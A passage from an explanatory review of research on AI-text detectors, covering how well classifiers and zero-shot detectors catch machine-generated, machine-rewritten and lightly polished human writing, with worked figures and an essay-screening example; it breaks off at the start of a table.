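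The predictions were off by about 0.08 on average. The researchers suggest that a predicted ratio above 0.2 indicates that ChatGPT was involved, and one above 0.6 indicates that it produced most of the words. The median prediction was about 0.5 for polished abstracts and 0.65 for ChatGPT's answers in HC3.

These cut-offs are rough. Yang and colleagues chose them from the distribution of scores in their own data, and the human abstracts that their detector wrongly flagged had an average predicted ratio of around 0.3. Like any edit distance, the ratio also treats text that has only been reordered as heavily rewritten. A text that ChatGPT wrote from a prompt has no original to compare it with, so there is no true ratio to check the prediction against. Later detectors measure the extent of editing in other ways.

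### How far did the trained classifiers carry over?

A classifier is of little practical use if it works only on the prompt, field and model it was trained on. The 2023 papers tested classifiers on new prompts, fields and models, and whether training on machine text made one way helped them detect machine text made another way.

Detectors trained on polished text also did well on fully generated text, but the reverse did not hold. When Liu and colleagues trained CheckGPT on abstracts written from a title, it often caught only around 40% of the machine text from the other two tasks. When they trained it on polished abstracts, it also did well on the other kinds. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern across genres. RoBERTa trained on HPPT was 97% accurate on the answers in HC3, but when trained on HC3 it was only 53% accurate on HPPT. A likely reason is that fully generated text differs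 from human text in ways that are easier to detect than wording, and these differences disappear when the model starts from a human draft.

CheckGPT did only modestly worse on new prompts. Liu and colleagues wrote five other polishing instructions, such as asking ChatGPT to act as an expert editor, and CheckGPT caught between 90% and 97% of the results without retraining. They later tried more elaborate techniques, including having ChatGPT criticise and improve its own answer. Across all three tasks, versions of CheckGPT trained on a single prompt scored less than one percentage point lower on average, and 8.2 points lower at worst, than versions trained on several prompts.

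Moving between academic fields also worked fairly well, with accuracy mostly above 90% when the task stayed the same. Other genres were less predictable:

| Source of the polished text | Machine texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia introductions | 98% | 19% |
| Student letters about computers | 87% | 0% |
| Student stories about patience | 79% | 0.1% |
| BBC news | 91% | 0.1% |

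CheckGPT therefore made different mistakes on different genres. It flagged almost a fifth of the human Wikipedia introductions and missed a fifth of the polished stories. A single accuracy figure would not show this, and someone using the detector on a new genre would not know which mistake to expect.

There is less evidence on new models. CheckGPT caught 96% of abstracts that GPT-4 had polished, but GPT-4 is closely related to the model that produced CheckGPT's training data. In a much smaller test with Google's Bard, it caught 44 of 51. Liu and colleagues found that Bard had sometimes changed only a few words, such as the tense of a verb, and argue that it was reasonable to label those texts "human". Yang and colleagues also report good results with Llama 2 and with Chinese abstracts, but they trained new classifiers for both, so their results show that others can repeat the method but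 not that a finished detector would work on a new model or language.

Liu and colleagues also ran CheckGPT outside the prepared datasets, on about 450,000 computer science abstracts from arXiv. It flagged 1.1% of those posted before GPT-3's release in 2020, close to the false-positive rate in their own tests. It flagged 26% of those from December 2023. Nobody knows how many of the later abstracts a model had edited, but the low rate for the earlier ones suggests that the detector was not simply flagging unfamiliar human abstracts.

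Tests by other groups were less encouraging. *LLM-DetectAIve* (2024) describes a trained detector with a separate class for human text that a machine has polished. The detector did much worse on unfamiliar genres and models, including those in MixSet, a collection in which two-thirds of the texts are polished human writing. MixSet was also the hardest part of the English test in *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (2025), a competition with 36 entries. Most teams scored between 65% and 75% on it, while the top five scored around 80% or higher on more familiar material. The competition paper attributes the difficulty to unfamiliar genres such as game reviews and speeches, so polishing may explain only part of it.

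## What does a model change in a text when it rewrites it?

Rewriting is an example of the capybara problem, because the model has the original text in its input and the detector does not. This explains much of the difficulty detectors had with rephrased text in the 2023 experiments.

In the ferry passage, once the model has written "my favourite was *Second*", the next word is almost certain to be "Mortgage", because that is the name in the original. Suppose the model gives that word a probability of 0.95, and a detector that has only the rewrite gives it 0.001. The surprise of a word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so it is 0.05 for the model and 6.91 for the detector. The difference, 6.86, is information that came from the ferry passenger.

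### Why a rewrite looks less machine-written

The sum of these differences over a whole text is its pointwise mutual information, or PMI, with the source. If x is the source and y is the rewrite, then

PMI(x; y) = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

where p(y | x) is the probability of the rewrite given the source, and p(y) is its probability without the source. Rearranging gives

−log p(y) = −log p(y | x) + PMI(x; y)

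The surprise the detector measures equals the surprise for the writing model plus the information carried over from the source. The figures below are invented examples for 100-token passages.

| Text | Surprise for the writing model | Information carried over | Surprise for the detector | Log-perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct generation | 100 | 10 (from the topic) | 110 | 1.10 |
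| Rewritten human text | 60 | 170 (from the source) | 230 | 2.30 |
| Human text | n/a | n/a | 270 | 2.70 |

A detector that flagged every text that scored below 2.0 would catch the direct generation and miss the rewrite. But the rewrite was more predictable to the model that wrote them both. The 2023 restaurant reviews had the same order of mean perplexity.

Rewriting a machine text should have less effect, because a source cannot contribute more information than it contains. If a model rewrote the direct generation in the table, the source could contribute at most 110. If the writing model's surprise were again 60, the log-perplexity of the result would be at most 1.70, still below the threshold. Real comparisons are less clear-cut, partly because models also change human text more than machine text (an average edit distance of 0.60 against 0.35 in Perrone and Romano).

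The corrections in Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars have little effect on "Mortgage" because the word is far less likely than the alternatives a model would predict in the same place.

Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024) came close to testing this argument in *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*. They had Llama 2 summarise news articles, then tested whether detectors could distinguish the summaries from 200 human-written news texts. Most of the detectors used probabilities from an older model, GPT-2 XL. They scored each summary twice, once alone and once with the request and the original article placed before it.

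| Detector | AUROC without the prompt | AUROC with the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-likelihood | 0.474 | 0.998 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.819 | 0.958 |
| Binoculars | 0.877 | 0.999 |

Without the article, plain log-likelihood did no better than chance. The newer detectors did better, so their corrections recover part of what is lost. The right-hand column makes the detectors look better than they are, though, because only the machine texts came with their prompts. A human summary would also become more predictable given the article it summarises. A summary leaves out most of its source, so these results are only a rough guide to rewriting.

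The formula also assumes that the detector scores the text with the same model that wrote it, or a similar one. If the detector uses a different model, with probabilities q, the surprise it measures has an extra term, log p(y) − log q(y), which is positive when the text is less likely under the detector's model than under the writer's.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Imitate Before Detect* that GPT-4 tends to use expressions such as "delve into" and "commendable" in places where a scorer trained on general text gives them a low probability. A rewrite can therefore look human to a detector that treats improbable words as a sign of human writing, both because it keeps the person's details and, separately, because it contains words the model tends to use.

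How surprising a text is depends on the model that scores it, and a different scoring model can even reverse the result. *HLPD* (2025) describes one tuned to prefer human style, which gives human text a higher probability than machine-revised text. The argument above is safest when the scoring model resembles the writing model, but the two don't have to match exactly, since Taguchi and colleagues used different models for writing and scoring.

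### What editing does to measurable style

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) uses simple counts rather than probabilities to test whether editing gives human text the same style as text a model writes from scratch.

The GEN corpus contains about 45,000 texts that were either written by humans or generated directly by one of eight models. They cover five genres: Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, arXiv abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. The corpus also contains 273,420 edited texts, which three of the models produced by applying 31 editing instructions to human originals. Some instructions ask for a paraphrase or a grammar check. Others ask for humour or extra detail, which goes beyond rewriting as defined here. Slightly more than half of the edited texts have an edit distance between 60% and 80%, so most of the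 editing was heavy.

The researchers described each text with 14 features, including sentence length, punctuation and readability. Three of them are central to the results:

| Feature | What it measures | Value for "The staff was slow and the soup arrived cold" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical diversity | Different words divided by all words | 8/9, or 0.89 |
| Lexical density | Share of words that are not function words such as "the" | 5/9, or 0.56 |
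| Entropy | How many different words there are and how evenly the text uses them | 2.95 bits |

Entropy here depends only on the word counts in the passage, not on how predictable the text is to a language model. Replacing the second "the" with a word not already in the passage would raise the entropy to 3.17 bits.

Generated texts had entropy about one standard deviation higher than human texts and lexical diversity about two standard deviations higher. Both features were useful for telling the two apart across nearly all the genres and models. A simple classifier using all 14 features correctly distinguished human from generated text 91.7% of the time, but only 79.5% of the time for one model, GPT-OSS 120B.

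Editing raised lexical diversity slightly (+0.24) but lowered entropy slightly (−0.28), so it did not produce the same increase in both. The direction of the entropy change depended on the editor, since GPT-OSS 120B raised entropy (+0.44). These figures are Cohen's d, the average change from original to edited version divided by the standard deviation of those changes.

Shan and colleagues name a change in lexical density as the main effect of editing, but their figures conflict. The main text reports a very large fall, −3.10. The appendix reports small or moderate rises for seven of the eight types of edit and almost no change for the other, grammar correction. Those changes cannot average out to a large fall. In the appendix's figures by genre, density also rises in every genre except Wikipedia. A modest rise therefore seems more likely, which would mean that density is not the largest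 effect for any type of edit.

The appendix gives these changes for five of the types:

| Type of edit | Diversity | Density | Entropy | Share of long words | Word count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar | −0.30 | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Paraphrasing | +0.62 | +0.40 | −0.10 | +0.62 | −0.42 |
| Clarity | +0.66 | +0.45 | −0.17 | +0.71 | −0.47 |
| Concision | +0.80 | +0.41 | −0.61 | +0.39 | −0.70 |
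| Adding detail | +0.07 | +0.30 | +0.47 | +0.38 | +0.19 |

Length may explain much of the change in diversity and entropy. A shorter text repeats fewer of its words, which raises diversity, and contains fewer different words, which lowers entropy. Requests for concision shortened the texts most and had the largest effects on both features, while requests for detail made texts longer and raised entropy. Shan and colleagues checked that length did not explain the pattern in generated text, but they did not check this for edited text.

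They then compared EditLens, the neural detector from Thai and colleagues, with a classifier that used the 14 features. EditLens takes the text itself as input, and the table gives the accuracy of its larger version.

| Task | 14 features | EditLens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human or generated? | 93.4% | 98.7% |
| Edited or generated? | 93.2% | 77.6% |
| Human or edited? | 69.8% | 93.1% |

By these features, edited text is much closer to human writing than to generated text. A classifier choosing among all three classes mistook 32% of the edited texts for human and only 5.5% for generated. EditLens's accuracies are slightly inflated because the researchers chose its thresholds on the test data, but its AUROC for human against edited text was also much higher, at 0.97 compared with 0.80.

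The generated class may also include rewritten human text. The sample arXiv prompt contains the instruction "Rephrase the abstract" and appears to supply the human abstract. If the other arXiv prompts were built the same way, about a fifth of the "generated" texts are rewritten human text.

### Words that models overuse

Shan and colleagues also found that some transition words were more frequent in edited text than in human text: "notably" was 27.1 times as frequent, "consequently" 20.6 times and "additionally" 6.1 times. But the formal phrases "hence" and "it is important to" were each less than a fifth as frequent as in human text.

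Such choices barely change the 14 features. Suppose an editor replaces "furthermore" with "additionally" in a passage that contains neither word elsewhere. The word count, lexical diversity, lexical density and entropy stay the same, and only the proportions of different kinds of letters shift a little. A neural detector takes the words themselves as input, so during training it can learn that "additionally" is evidence of editing. It can also learn that the word is stronger evidence at the start of a sentence, if the training data show this.

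One such word is still weak evidence because most passages won't contain it. If people used "notably" once in 100,000 words (an invented rate), a model that used it 27 times as often would include it in only about 8% of 300-word passages. A detector has to combine many weak signals like this, which is easier in a long text.

### Does a rewriter leave its own style on any text?

These overused words fit another account of rewriting, in which a model imposes its own recognisable style on every text, whoever wrote the original. A rewrite could then be hard to predict word by word and still closely resemble other rewrites.

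*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. It used 86 human essays from 2021, along with expert feedback and the writers' own revisions. When models edited the essays in response to the feedback, they all moved the essays' embeddings in the same direction, into a region that no human essay had occupied. Part of that movement may reflect content, since the models changed the essays' arguments as well as their style.

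*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that when several models polished and rephrased human texts, the texts became more alike in style but kept their meaning. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that rewriting also weakened the traces of an author's native language in English research abstracts, but treats this result as an upper bound because a single model rewrote every abstract in full.

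In *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) define style as whatever a paraphrase changes. They had a model paraphrase Reddit posts by 63,184 people, then trained a second model to reconstruct the originals. The second model received the paraphrase and two lists of numbers computed from the original post. One list came from a fixed network that represents meaning. The other came from a network that was still learning. Training pushed this network to capture what the paraphrase had removed, such as punctuation, sentence structure and word choice.

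The resulting measure of style can help detect machine text, because texts from a given model tend to cluster while human texts are more spread out. With five example texts from the model, the method scored 96 on a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates up to 1%. Binoculars, which uses no examples, scored 69. The method's score fell when a paraphrasing program reworded the machine texts, but it fell much less if the examples included paraphrased texts, which suggests that the paraphraser had a detectable style. The experiment did not test rewritten human text.

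When a model rewrites a text, some features of the earlier text remain. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, found that models differ from people, and from one another, in how often they use particular word sequences and parts of speech. These differences carried over from one genre to another. A classifier based on them still worked after paraphrasing, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.99 to 0.76.

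In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which of eight models had written a text. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Version of the text | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 81.4% |
| Fully paraphrased by another model | 71.9% |
| Paraphrased, then stripped of opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation | 55.9% |

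Accuracy would have dropped to chance if the paraphrasing model had completely replaced the original style and the eight models had differed in nothing else. Some of what survived is probably content, since models also differ in which points they make. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this explanation, because its classifiers could still identify the original model after another model had rewritten or translated the text. Accuracy stayed well above chance even for summaries, which lose most of the original wording.

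All three fingerprint studies started from machine text. Parts of a human author's style and content probably survive rewriting in the same way, but these studies did not test that.

The two accounts are compatible because they are about different measurements. The information argument applies when a detector scores a rewrite by its probability, without seeing the source, using a model similar to the one that wrote it, and it matters most when the source is full of specific details. The rewriter's style matters more for a detector trained on similar rewrites, provided the text is long enough and the model has changed enough of it. In GEN, EditLens recognised 99% of edited texts with an edit distance between 60% and 80%, but only 47% of those at 20% or below.

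## How much does detection fall when a model rewrites human text?

The best measurement comes from ARB, a dataset by Perrone and Romano. By 2023, researchers had shown that paraphrasing machine text could hide it from the detectors of the time. ARB compares paraphrased machine text with human text reworded by the same model.

The dataset starts from 600 BBC news articles, 600 Reddit stories and 600 web pages, all between 150 and 500 words long. Four small open models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) each produced three texts for each human text: a direct generation on the same topic, a rewrite of the human text, and a rewrite of that direct generation. That makes 7,200 texts of each kind.

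Perrone and Romano ran five detectors on all of them without retraining any. Two were Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, the likelihood-based detectors described earlier. RADAR's developers trained it against a paraphrasing model so that it would still recognise machine text after rewording. BERT-Defense and RoBERTa-Defense are ordinary trained classifiers from a 2023 study.

For each genre, the researchers set the threshold at a 1% false-positive rate, or about six of the 600 human texts. They used the same human texts for all three comparisons, so the threshold stayed the same and a lower detection rate means that the machine texts scored lower. The table gives the share of machine texts caught, averaged over the twelve combinations of genre and model.

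| Detector | Direct generation | Rewritten machine text | Rewritten human text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |
| RoBERTa-Defense | 1.9% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| BERT-Defense | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Detection by Binoculars falls by 78 percentage points when the model rewrites human text, but by only about 10 when it rewrites its own. Detection by RADAR falls by 55 points on rewritten human text and by two on rewritten machine text, which its developers trained it to detect.

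The ranking of the detectors also changes. Binoculars does slightly better than Fast-DetectGPT on directly generated text, but Fast-DetectGPT catches twice as many rewritten human texts. Anyone who chose between them using an ordinary benchmark of directly generated text would pick the one that is worse at catching rewritten text.

The last two rows are weak evidence about rewriting, because those detectors catch almost no machine text even when a model generates it directly. BERT-Defense's AUROC on direct generation is 0.21, far below chance.

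Chance in the choice of texts doesn't explain the losses. When Perrone and Romano repeatedly resampled their texts, the 95% interval for rewritten human text was 26% to 35% for Fast-DetectGPT and 14% to 17% for Binoculars. Binoculars did better on rewritten stories than on rewritten news or web pages. Some detectors did worse on Qwen's rewrites than on Llama's, but no model's rewrites were the hardest for every detector to catch.

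### AUROC makes the loss look smaller

| Detector | AUROC, direct generation | AUROC, rewritten machine text | AUROC, rewritten human text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.990 | 0.971 | 0.874 |
| Binoculars | 0.983 | 0.952 | 0.666 |
| RADAR | 0.913 | 0.903 | 0.596 |

AUROC alone understates how much worse Fast-DetectGPT does on rewritten human text. Its AUROC is a respectable 0.874, only about an eighth lower than on direct generation, but its detection rate at 1% false positives falls by two-thirds.

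Binoculars and RADAR do badly by either measure. Their AUROCs are 0.67 and 0.60, so no threshold would make them good at detecting rewritten human text.

### What this would mean for 1,000 essays

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays with Binoculars. Students wrote 800 of them unaided and had a model rewrite their drafts of the other 200. The middle column below shows the result if the detector performs as it did on ARB. The right-hand column assumes that a model wrote the 200 essays from a topic instead.

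| | 200 rewritten essays | 200 direct generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-worded essays caught | 30 | 187 |
| Machine-worded essays missed | 170 | 13 |
| Unaided essays wrongly flagged | 8 | 8 |
| Unaided essays as a share of all flagged | 21% | 4% |

Binoculars flags eight innocent writers either way, but when the other essays are rewrites, those eight make up about a fifth of everyone flagged.

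The university would also underestimate how many students had used a model. If it corrected its count of 38 flagged essays for a 1% false-positive rate and assumed the 93.5% detection rate for directly generated text, it would conclude that about 3% of the essays were machine-worded, when the true figure is 20%.

Fast-DetectGPT would do better, catching about 62 of the 200 rewrites and missing about 138. These figures are all rough because ARB contains no student essays, and a threshold set on news or stories might flag more or less than 1% of student essays. A university might also permit this kind of rewriting, in which case the 30 students caught would have done nothing wrong.

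### Is the cause the human source or the amount of rewriting?

In ARB, the models changed the human texts more, although the instructions for the two kinds of rewriting were almost the same. Rewritten human text may therefore be hard to detect because of these larger changes rather than its human origin.

| | Human text to rewrite | Machine text to rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit distance | 0.602 | 0.348 |
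| Jaccard similarity | 0.463 | 0.587 |
| Length compared with the source | 80% | 89% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.886 | 0.949 |

Origin and amount of change are therefore confounded, as Perrone and Romano acknowledge. They do not claim that origin alone caused the gap.

The amount of change can't be the whole explanation either. Before any rewriting, Fast-DetectGPT flags 1% of the human texts and 91% of the machine texts, so the text's origin must matter a great deal when the rewriting is light. ARB leaves open how quickly the two rates approach each other as the rewriting gets heavier, and whether they meet.

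A rough calculation suggests that, at the rewriting strength used in ARB, detectors still flag rewritten machine text much more often than rewritten human text. Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell 13 points when machine text was rewritten at an edit distance of 0.35. If the loss grew in proportion to the edit distance, it would be about 22 points at ARB's 0.60, and the detector would still flag 69% of the rewritten machine texts, compared with 31% of the rewritten human texts. For Binoculars, the same calculation gives about 75% and 15%. The loss may not be proportional, but Perrone and Romano also cite a 2026 benchmark by Baidya and colleagues in which a second model rewrote machine text at several strengths, and every detector's AUROC stayed above 0.857 even at the heaviest.

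Whether heavier rewriting makes human text easier or harder to detect may depend on the detector. More of the words come from the model, which should help a detector that recognises the model's style. In Shan and colleagues' data, EditLens caught far more of the heavily edited texts than of the lightly edited ones. But in *DetectZoo*, Fast-DetectGPT did much worse on texts that ChatGPT had rewritten than on texts it had only polished.

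Length doesn't explain the gap well. The rewritten human texts were longer on average than the rewritten machine texts (227 words versus 210), and longer texts are normally easier for a detector to classify.

Human sources may also contain more of the specific, hard-to-predict detail that carries over into a rewrite. A BBC article is full of names, figures and quotations, while a small model given only a one-sentence summary of the article must invent such details or omit them.

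An experiment to separate these explanations could work like this:

1. For each human text, list all its facts and have a model write a new text of the same length from the list. The human and machine sources then contain the same details. Keep a set of ordinary direct generations, written from the topic alone, for comparison.
2. Have one model rewrite every source at several strengths, from replacing a few words to changing as much as possible, until all three sets cover the same range of edit distances.
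3. Plot the detection rate at 1% false positives against edit distance for each set.

If the curves for human and machine sources met at an edit distance of about 0.6, the amount of rewriting would explain the gap in ARB. If they stayed far apart even with the same details, something else about human writing would remain after the rewrite. If machine texts written from the fact list were much harder to detect than those written from a topic, detail would be an important part of the explanation.

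The researchers would have to control the strength of the rewriting through the instructions. The human texts in ARB that changed little are probably the ones that already read like model prose, so reusing only those would bias the comparison.

### Do other datasets show the same pattern?

Three other datasets bear on the question, though none repeats ARB's comparison on texts of similar length.

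Zha, Min and Shanu (2025), in *PADBen*, also distinguish paraphrased human text from paraphrased machine text. They collected 16,233 human texts that already had human-written paraphrases. Models then paraphrased the human originals, wrote new texts by completing sentences, and paraphrased those new texts up to three times. The researchers tested 11 detectors, seven of which were general chat models prompted for a judgement. The table gives AUROCs for two of the other four when given one text at a time.

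| Comparison | RADAR | Fast-DetectGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human original against direct generation | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Human original against machine text paraphrased three times | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Human paraphrase against model's paraphrase of human text | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Model's paraphrase of human text against model's paraphrase of machine text | 0.63 | 0.50 |

RADAR's results agree with ARB. RADAR detects machine text as well after three paraphrases as when it is directly generated, but does noticeably worse when the source text is human. Fast-DetectGPT has no such gap, scoring 0.57 in both cases. Zha and colleagues conclude that detectors can identify paraphrased machine text but fail on paraphrased human text, which is too general a conclusion to draw from one detector.

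PADBen's argument also rests partly on the comparison in the last row, where a model chose the words of both texts, so a detector that relies on wording should do badly. PADBen does not include ARB's comparison between human originals and a model's rewrites of human text. Its closest task is the one in the third row, which uses human paraphrases.

PADBen is weak support for ARB. Most of its texts are also very short, because they come largely from collections of paired sentences. Even on directly generated text, RADAR caught only about 6% at a 1% false-positive rate, so its detection rate had little room to fall.

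HLPC, an older dataset, helps test whether any rewording makes a text look machine-written, even when a person does it. Lau and Zubiaga (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Human-written Paraphrases in LLM-generated Text Detection*, collected 150 human texts, 150 human paraphrases, 150 machine texts and 150 paraphrases of machine text. The human material came from news, Quora questions and tweets. They then tested how well OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector could distinguish the paraphrases of machine text from the human originals, and then from the human paraphrases.

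When DIPPER, a paraphrasing program, reworded the machine text once, AUROC was 0.91 against the originals and 0.88 against the human paraphrases. The detection rate at 1% false positives rose from 29% to 36%. With BART, another paraphrasing program, AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.84 and the detection rate rose from 21% to 28%. On average, human rewording therefore made the texts look only slightly more like machine text, if at all.

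These detection rates are rough because each comparison includes only 150 human texts. The machine text came from GPT-2 XL and OPT-1.3B, which are far weaker than current models, and some of the texts counted as human paraphrases are one-sentence summaries of whole BBC articles. HLPC has no model rewrites of human text, so it can't confirm ARB's main result.

### Wikipedia editing

*TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from research on how Wikipedia editors use language models. In the only rewriting task, the model makes a biased passage neutral, as Wikipedia's rules require. In the others, it writes an opening paragraph from retrieved material, continues a paragraph or summarises an article.

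The researchers tested four ready-made detectors on English text by GPT-4o. For comparison, they had GPT-4o write whole articles from a title. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Detector | Article from a title | Summary | Passage made neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 97% | 58% | 53% |
| RADAR | 92% | 54% | 55% |
| Desklib | 93% | 72% | 55% |
| e5-small | 98% | 70% | 56% |

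All four detectors perform close to chance on the neutral passages. GPT-4o also wrote the summaries from a human source that the detector didn't have, and accuracy again fell well below the figure for whole articles, although the summaries aren't rewritten human text in the sense used here.

The fall from 97% to 53% overstates the effect of rewriting, partly because much of the neutralising data consists of single sentences, which are harder to classify than longer passages. In a separate experiment with six models, Quaremba and colleagues found that Binoculars was 52% accurate on English sentences and 57% on paragraphs. mDeBERTa, a classifier they had trained on the task, was 63% accurate on sentences and 81% on paragraphs.

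The other reason is that making a sentence neutral may take very little rewriting. An editor could fix "Neural networks are the best model in deep learning" by replacing "the best" with "a common". No detector could reasonably tell from the finished sentence whether a person or a model made that change. TSM-Bench is good evidence that detectors struggle with the small edits people make on Wikipedia, but weaker evidence about thorough rewrites like those in ARB.

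### Commercial detectors and newer models

ARB covers no commercial models or detectors, and few published studies test commercial detectors on human text rewritten by recent commercial models. Two studies from 2026 are large enough to be useful, though companies have released newer models since.

The leading commercial detectors do very well on directly generated text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 texts that GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from the first four words of those human texts.

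Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested the same two companies' detectors on scientific abstracts that Gemini 3 Flash had rewritten. The abstracts came from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. The 306 published between 2013 and 2015 give the most useful results, because no chatbot could have helped write the originals.

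| What Gemini received | Flagged by Pangram 3.2 | Flagged by GPTZero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (the original abstract) | 0% | 0% |
| The abstract | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| The abstract and the article | 80.1% | 45.4% |
| The article only, to write a new abstract | 97.4% | 84.3% |

There were no false positives in 306 abstracts, so the true false positive rate is probably below 1%, which makes these figures roughly comparable with ARB's. As in ARB, both detectors catch fewer rewrites than new abstracts, but Pangram's detection rate falls by 33 points and Binoculars' by 78. The new abstracts were also based on human text, the article, so they contrast less with the rewrites than text written from only a topic would.

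The detectors again look better when measured by AUROC, which was 0.98 for Pangram and 0.92 for GPTZero on the rewritten abstracts. At the fixed threshold of 0.5, however, Pangram missed a third of them and GPTZero nearly two-thirds. The high AUROCs suggest that a lower threshold might have caught more of these rewrites with few extra false positives, but anyone who lowered it would need to check the effect on other human writing.

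Pangram flagged a higher share, 80%, of the rewrites of abstracts from 2023 to 2025. But it also flagged 15% of the originals from those years, some of which a model had probably edited before publication. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the detector works better on recent text.

One weakness of the study is that Karr and colleagues asked Gemini to make each abstract "sound better and more human-like", which adds an aim that Perrone and Romano deliberately left out. A plain request to reword the abstract might have given a different detection rate. Karr and colleagues also didn't measure how much Gemini changed the abstracts or whether it kept their scientific meaning.

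Saha, Juneja and colleagues tested lighter rewriting in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). They had five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, improve the grammar, flow and clarity of peer reviews written in 2017 or earlier while keeping the structure and content. Pangram 3.0 and GPTZero can label a text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human".

| Detector | Polished reviews labelled "AI" | "Mixed" | "Human" |
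| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram 3.0 | 3.1% | 22.2% | 74.7% |
| GPTZero | 3.4% | 86.1% | 10.5% |

GPTZero and Pangram each gave the label "AI" to between 96% and 99% of the reviews that the same models had written from the paper alone. They each gave that label to about 3% of the polished reviews. If "Mixed" also counts as detection, GPTZero detected 90% of the polished reviews and Pangram 25%.

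That puts GPTZero well ahead, but Pangram was ahead on the rewritten abstracts. The studies differ in genre, strength of rewriting, version of Pangram and how they turned its output into a verdict, so they don't settle which product is better at detecting rewritten text.

Saha and colleagues also tested the open detectors, with thresholds strict enough to flag none of a separate set of human reviews. Fast-DetectGPT caught about 70% of the fully generated reviews and 4.6% of the polished ones. Binoculars caught about 22% and 0.1%. Binoculars' 93.5% on ARB's direct generations evidently doesn't carry over to newer models, a different genre and a stricter threshold, even when no human text is involved.

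Results may also vary from one rewrite of the same text to the next. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes informal trials in which GPT paraphrased a single human text several times, and Pangram's verdicts ranged from "entirely human" to "entirely AI". The paper says these trials are not a benchmark. ARB has only one rewrite of each text by each model, and the abstracts study has only one for each instruction, so neither can show whether a rewrite was hard to detect because of the original text or by chance. Having the same model rewrite each text ten times would separate the two.

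## Why do detectors flag human writing that AI has only polished?

Detectors that miss many thorough rewrites can also flag human writing in which a model has corrected little more than the punctuation. A student who asked a chatbot only to tidy an essay could therefore be accused of having it write the essay. The main evidence comes from APT-Eval, a dataset introduced in *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) to test how detectors respond to different amounts of polishing.

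### The APT-Eval experiment

Saha and Feizi started with 300 human texts, 50 each from blogs, emails, news, game reviews, paper abstracts and speeches. Five models each polished every text eleven times, with a different instruction each time. Four instructions asked for extremely minor, minor, slightly major or major polishing. The other seven gave an exact number of words to edit, equal to 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 35%, 50% or 75% of the text. Saha and Feizi then removed any version with an embedding similarity to the original below 0.85, which left about 15,000 texts, including the originals.

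One of their examples is a blog post about moving house. When asked for extremely minor polishing, GPT-4o capitalised "wednesday" and "i", added a few commas, and put film titles between asterisks, which many programs display as italics. Few readers would say GPT-4o wrote the post.

The researchers tested twelve detectors, including Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars, RADAR and three commercial products. For each one, they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the 300 human texts and 300 fully machine-written ones.

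GLTR, an older detector based on how highly a language model ranks each word, flagged 6.8% of the untouched human texts. After extremely minor polishing by GPT-4o, it flagged 40.9%. When the instruction was to edit only 1% of the words, it still flagged 26.9%. The commercial detectors also reacted strongly to extremely minor polishing by Llama 2 7B, the oldest of the five models:

| Detector | Untouched texts flagged | Flagged after "extremely minor" polishing by Llama 2 7B |
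| --- | --- | --- |
| GLTR | 6.8% | 52.3% |
| ZeroGPT | 3.7% | 32.3% |
| Pangram | 0% | 42.6% |
| GPTZero | 7.5% | 64.7% |

Some of the rates for untouched texts may be too low. GLTR's 6.83% would be 20.5 texts out of 300, and the rates for seven other detectors don't match a whole number of texts either. All twelve rates do match a whole number out of 600, so Saha and Feizi may have divided the number of false positives by the combined number of human and machine texts. GLTR's true rate would then be 13.7%, and polishing by GPT-4o would have tripled it rather than multiplied it by six. The correction would matter more for Fast-DetectGPT, whose rate would be 12% rather than 6%, higher than the 10% it flagged after 1% edits.

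Several detectors flagged lightly polished text about as often as heavily polished text. One of OpenAI's old GPT-2 detectors flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts when a model was asked to edit 1% of the words and 9.6% when it was asked to edit 75%. A flag from either detector is therefore poor evidence of how much a model changed the text.

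### How minor was "extremely minor"?

Some models followed the instructions better than others. The table shows each model's average edit distance from the original and the share of its texts flagged, averaged over the twelve detectors.

| Polishing model | Edit distance, "extremely minor" | Flagged | Edit distance, "major" | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
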